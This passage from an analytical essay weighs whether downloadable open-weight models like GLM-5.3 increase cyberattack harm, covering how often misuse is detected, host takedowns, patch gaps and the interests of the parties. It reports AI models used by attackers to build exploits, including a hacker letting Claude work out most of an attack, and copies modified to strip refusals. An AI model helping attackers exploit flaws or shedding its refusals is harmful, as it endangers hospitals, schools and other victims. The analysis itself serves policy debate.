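Suppose attackers had used downloaded weights in 50 successful attacks, and that investigators identify the model and publish the finding in 2% of such cases. The chance that the public would have heard of none of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The 50 attacks and the 2% rate are invented, but the true rate of identification is probably low. Victims see commands and files, which look much the same whichever model wrote them. Some victims never discover the break-in, and others prefer not to publish what they know. Lambert's evidence also covered only six weeks, which is short for an investigation.

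Misuse of closed models is more likely to be reported because their providers keep logs and sometimes publish what they find. This difference alone could make closed models account for most documented cases, even if attackers used open and closed models equally.

The logs can't be the whole explanation, though. OALABS and SOCRadar worked from files that attackers had left behind, not from a provider's records, and those files also pointed to models running on commercial services. This suggests that attackers have relied mainly on such services so far. But this sample is skewed in another way, because attackers careless enough to leave their files where researchers can read them may also be careless about a provider's logs. The patient spy Saxe describes would not appear in either the abandoned files or the logs.

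The public would notice a catastrophe even if nobody could identify the model involved. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 to shut down hospitals across a country, the closures would have been reported within a day. No such event had happened by December, which is evidence against the most alarming forecasts from April, at least for the first three months after the release. It is much weaker evidence about whether downloadable models have helped cause a few hundred extra break-ins.

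The third premise is plausible but unproven. Open weights clearly offer attackers privacy and lower prices, but the known attackers have managed well enough without either. The gain may grow if closed laboratories improve their safeguards, because attackers who can no longer get help from a closed model will have more reason to use an open one.

### What removal by a host could prevent

A host can do little about a model that has already spread. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash takes up about 320 gigabytes at one byte per weight, which an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second connection could download in about seven hours. Anyone with a copy can pass it on through a file-sharing network that has no central server to shut down. Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should concentrate on protecting their systems.

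A good reply comes from another part of the same article, where Uren describes Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against criminal networks. Some of the networks recovered within months. The malware service Bumblebee, for example, went down in May 2024 and was back by October. Uren compares the campaign to mowing a lawn and still considers it worthwhile, because rebuilding takes criminals time and makes them distrust one another. Removing models from a popular platform could have a similar effect, because a criminal would have to find a copy elsewhere and trust a stranger not to have hidden malware in it.

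The comparison is limited because a criminal network needs servers that stay online, so each police raid interrupts it, whereas a downloaded model keeps working after the host deletes its page. Removing a model therefore affects only people who don't yet have a copy.

How much damage a takedown prevents depends on what the people it stops could have done with the model. Suppose there are 1,000 would-be attackers, of whom 50 are skilled and would each cause $1 million of damage. The other 950 are unskilled and would each cause $10,000. If a takedown stops half of the unskilled attackers and none of the skilled ones, it stops nearly half of all attackers but prevents only 8% of the damage.

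If a better model let each unskilled attacker cause $200,000 of damage, the same takedown would prevent about 40% of the total. Friction therefore becomes more valuable as models make up for more of their users' lack of skill. The hacker in the OALABS case gave Claude vague instructions and let it work out most of the attack, which suggests that models are already making up for missing skill.

Alan Woodward's distinction between a skilled person modifying a model and a platform distributing the result to everyone is strongest here. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann may be right that removing refusals only makes a model answer questions, but distributing the modified model most helps people who couldn't have modified it themselves. The money they save matters less. Anthropic's figures imply a price of about $2 per chip-hour, so running eight chips costs about $384 a day, and the $4,400 saved would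 pay for less than 12 days. Someone who can afford to run the full GLM-5.3 for long can also afford to modify it or pay someone else to do it.

Many unskilled attackers will use a company that runs such a large model for them, as the ransomware affiliates did with other models, instead of downloading it. Deleting the file from Hugging Face does not stop access through a service that already runs the model. Removing downloads matters more for smaller models that run on one machine, though those models are usually less dangerous.

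The fourth premise therefore holds in a modest form. Taking down modified copies, especially those that uploaders advertise for attacks, would probably keep them from some unskilled users, but taking down the official GLM-5.3 in December 2026 would mostly inconvenience honest users. A host can do more to limit access in the first hours after a model's release, when few copies exist, but it would need to know by then how capable the model was.

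### The same model before and after a patch

Whether the harm exceeds the benefit depends partly on whether attackers or defenders can use the model faster. Defenders have an advantage when they find a flaw first and repair it quietly, but they lose that advantage when they publish the repair, because attackers can tell from the change where the flaw was.

The Firefox experiment relied on this delay, which Ament and colleagues call the patch gap. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's source code before the new version reaches users. Firefox now updates weekly. If a fix appears halfway through the week and GLM-5.3 takes 12 to 48 hours to turn it into an attack, the attacker then has one and a half to three days to use it before the update goes out. Users who postpone the update remain at risk for longer.

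A model that helps defenders write a patch sooner doesn't shorten the time companies are exposed after the patch is published. Suppose a company takes 20 days to install a published patch. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit from it, the company is safe. If they need two days, it is exposed for 18. Writing the patch in an hour instead of a month doesn't change how long the company or the attackers take after it is published.

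PHP2Shell followed this pattern. Le Fil IA reports that OpenAI's models found the flaws in August and that the people involved kept them secret until the patch on October 21. This gave defenders a head start of about two months. Four days after the patch, attackers were taking over firewalls that contained PHP. Owners of such equipment often have to wait for the manufacturer to adapt a patch before they can install it.

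The number of new flaws makes it harder to install fixes promptly. According to Le Fil IA, the monthly count of publicly catalogued flaws rose from about 4,000 in April to 15,000 in October, or roughly 500 a day. A hospital technician can't read 500 notices a day, although most will concern software the hospital doesn't use.

Defenders also benefit from open weights in ways that closed models can't fully match. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that organisations can run open systems privately, limit what an agent may do and inspect records of why it acted. Clement Delangue, who wants every defender to have broad access to AI, can cite the company's own use of GLM-5.2 in July. Uren notes that experienced researchers are getting better at finding flaws with open-weight models, even those that trail the best closed ones. The Firefox experiment also helped defenders,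 because GLM-5.3's later attacks relied on an unpublished flaw, which Epoch AI reported and Mozilla fixed on October 27.

Saxe considers GLM-5.2 an emergency, but his position is close to Delangue's. He argues that because attackers already have open weights, the priority should be to get the best models to defenders, even if some attackers gain access to closed models as a result. In June, he thought defenders were fixing the flaws that AI found far faster than attackers were exploiting new ones. The October attack doesn't refute this, because it hit only 25 devices, but it shows how little time the remaining users had.

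Ament and colleagues decline to say how open-weight models will change the overall balance between attack and defence. That caution is sensible, because the harm and the benefit fall on different people at different times. A browser maker that can find flaws, fix them and distribute the fixes within days may benefit overall. A school with old equipment and no security staff is at risk as soon as the model is available, and benefits only when someone else's fix reaches it. Assessing the overall balance requires a judgement about how much weight to give the school's losses against the benefit of a safer browser for everyone.

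The fifth premise is therefore the weakest of the five as a general claim. It is easier to defend for the first months after a jump in capability, when attackers can already use the model but many security fixes aren't yet available. This supports delaying a release or temporarily restricting access much more strongly than it supports removing a model permanently. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship and getting them to users sooner. Those steps would help whichever model an attacker used.

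### Who profits from each answer

Almost everyone prominent in this dispute has money or reputation at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models, and both warn about open ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on August 17, three days after GLM-5.3 was announced, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng accuses the makers of proprietary models of lobbying harder because open-weight competitors have almost caught up.

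Companies that support open models have commercial interests too. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none of those companies is strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business is sharing models. Security companies can profit from alarm about open or closed models, because frightened customers buy protection.

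Some arguments for openness have nothing to do with sales or hacking. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest reason for open models, according to an October article from Newsroom America (2026). The fifth premise leaves out that benefit because it weighs harm only against the benefit to defenders. Someone who gives it great weight could therefore accept all five premises and still oppose a takedown.

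People's interests are a reason to check their claims, but not enough to dismiss them. Anthropic's disclosure of the espionage campaign deserves some extra credit because it embarrassed the company, though it also advertised the company's ability to catch spies. Lambert's willingness to publish his doubts deserves credit for the same reason. Neither side yet has the records to settle the central factual question of whether attackers are doing more damage because they can download these models.
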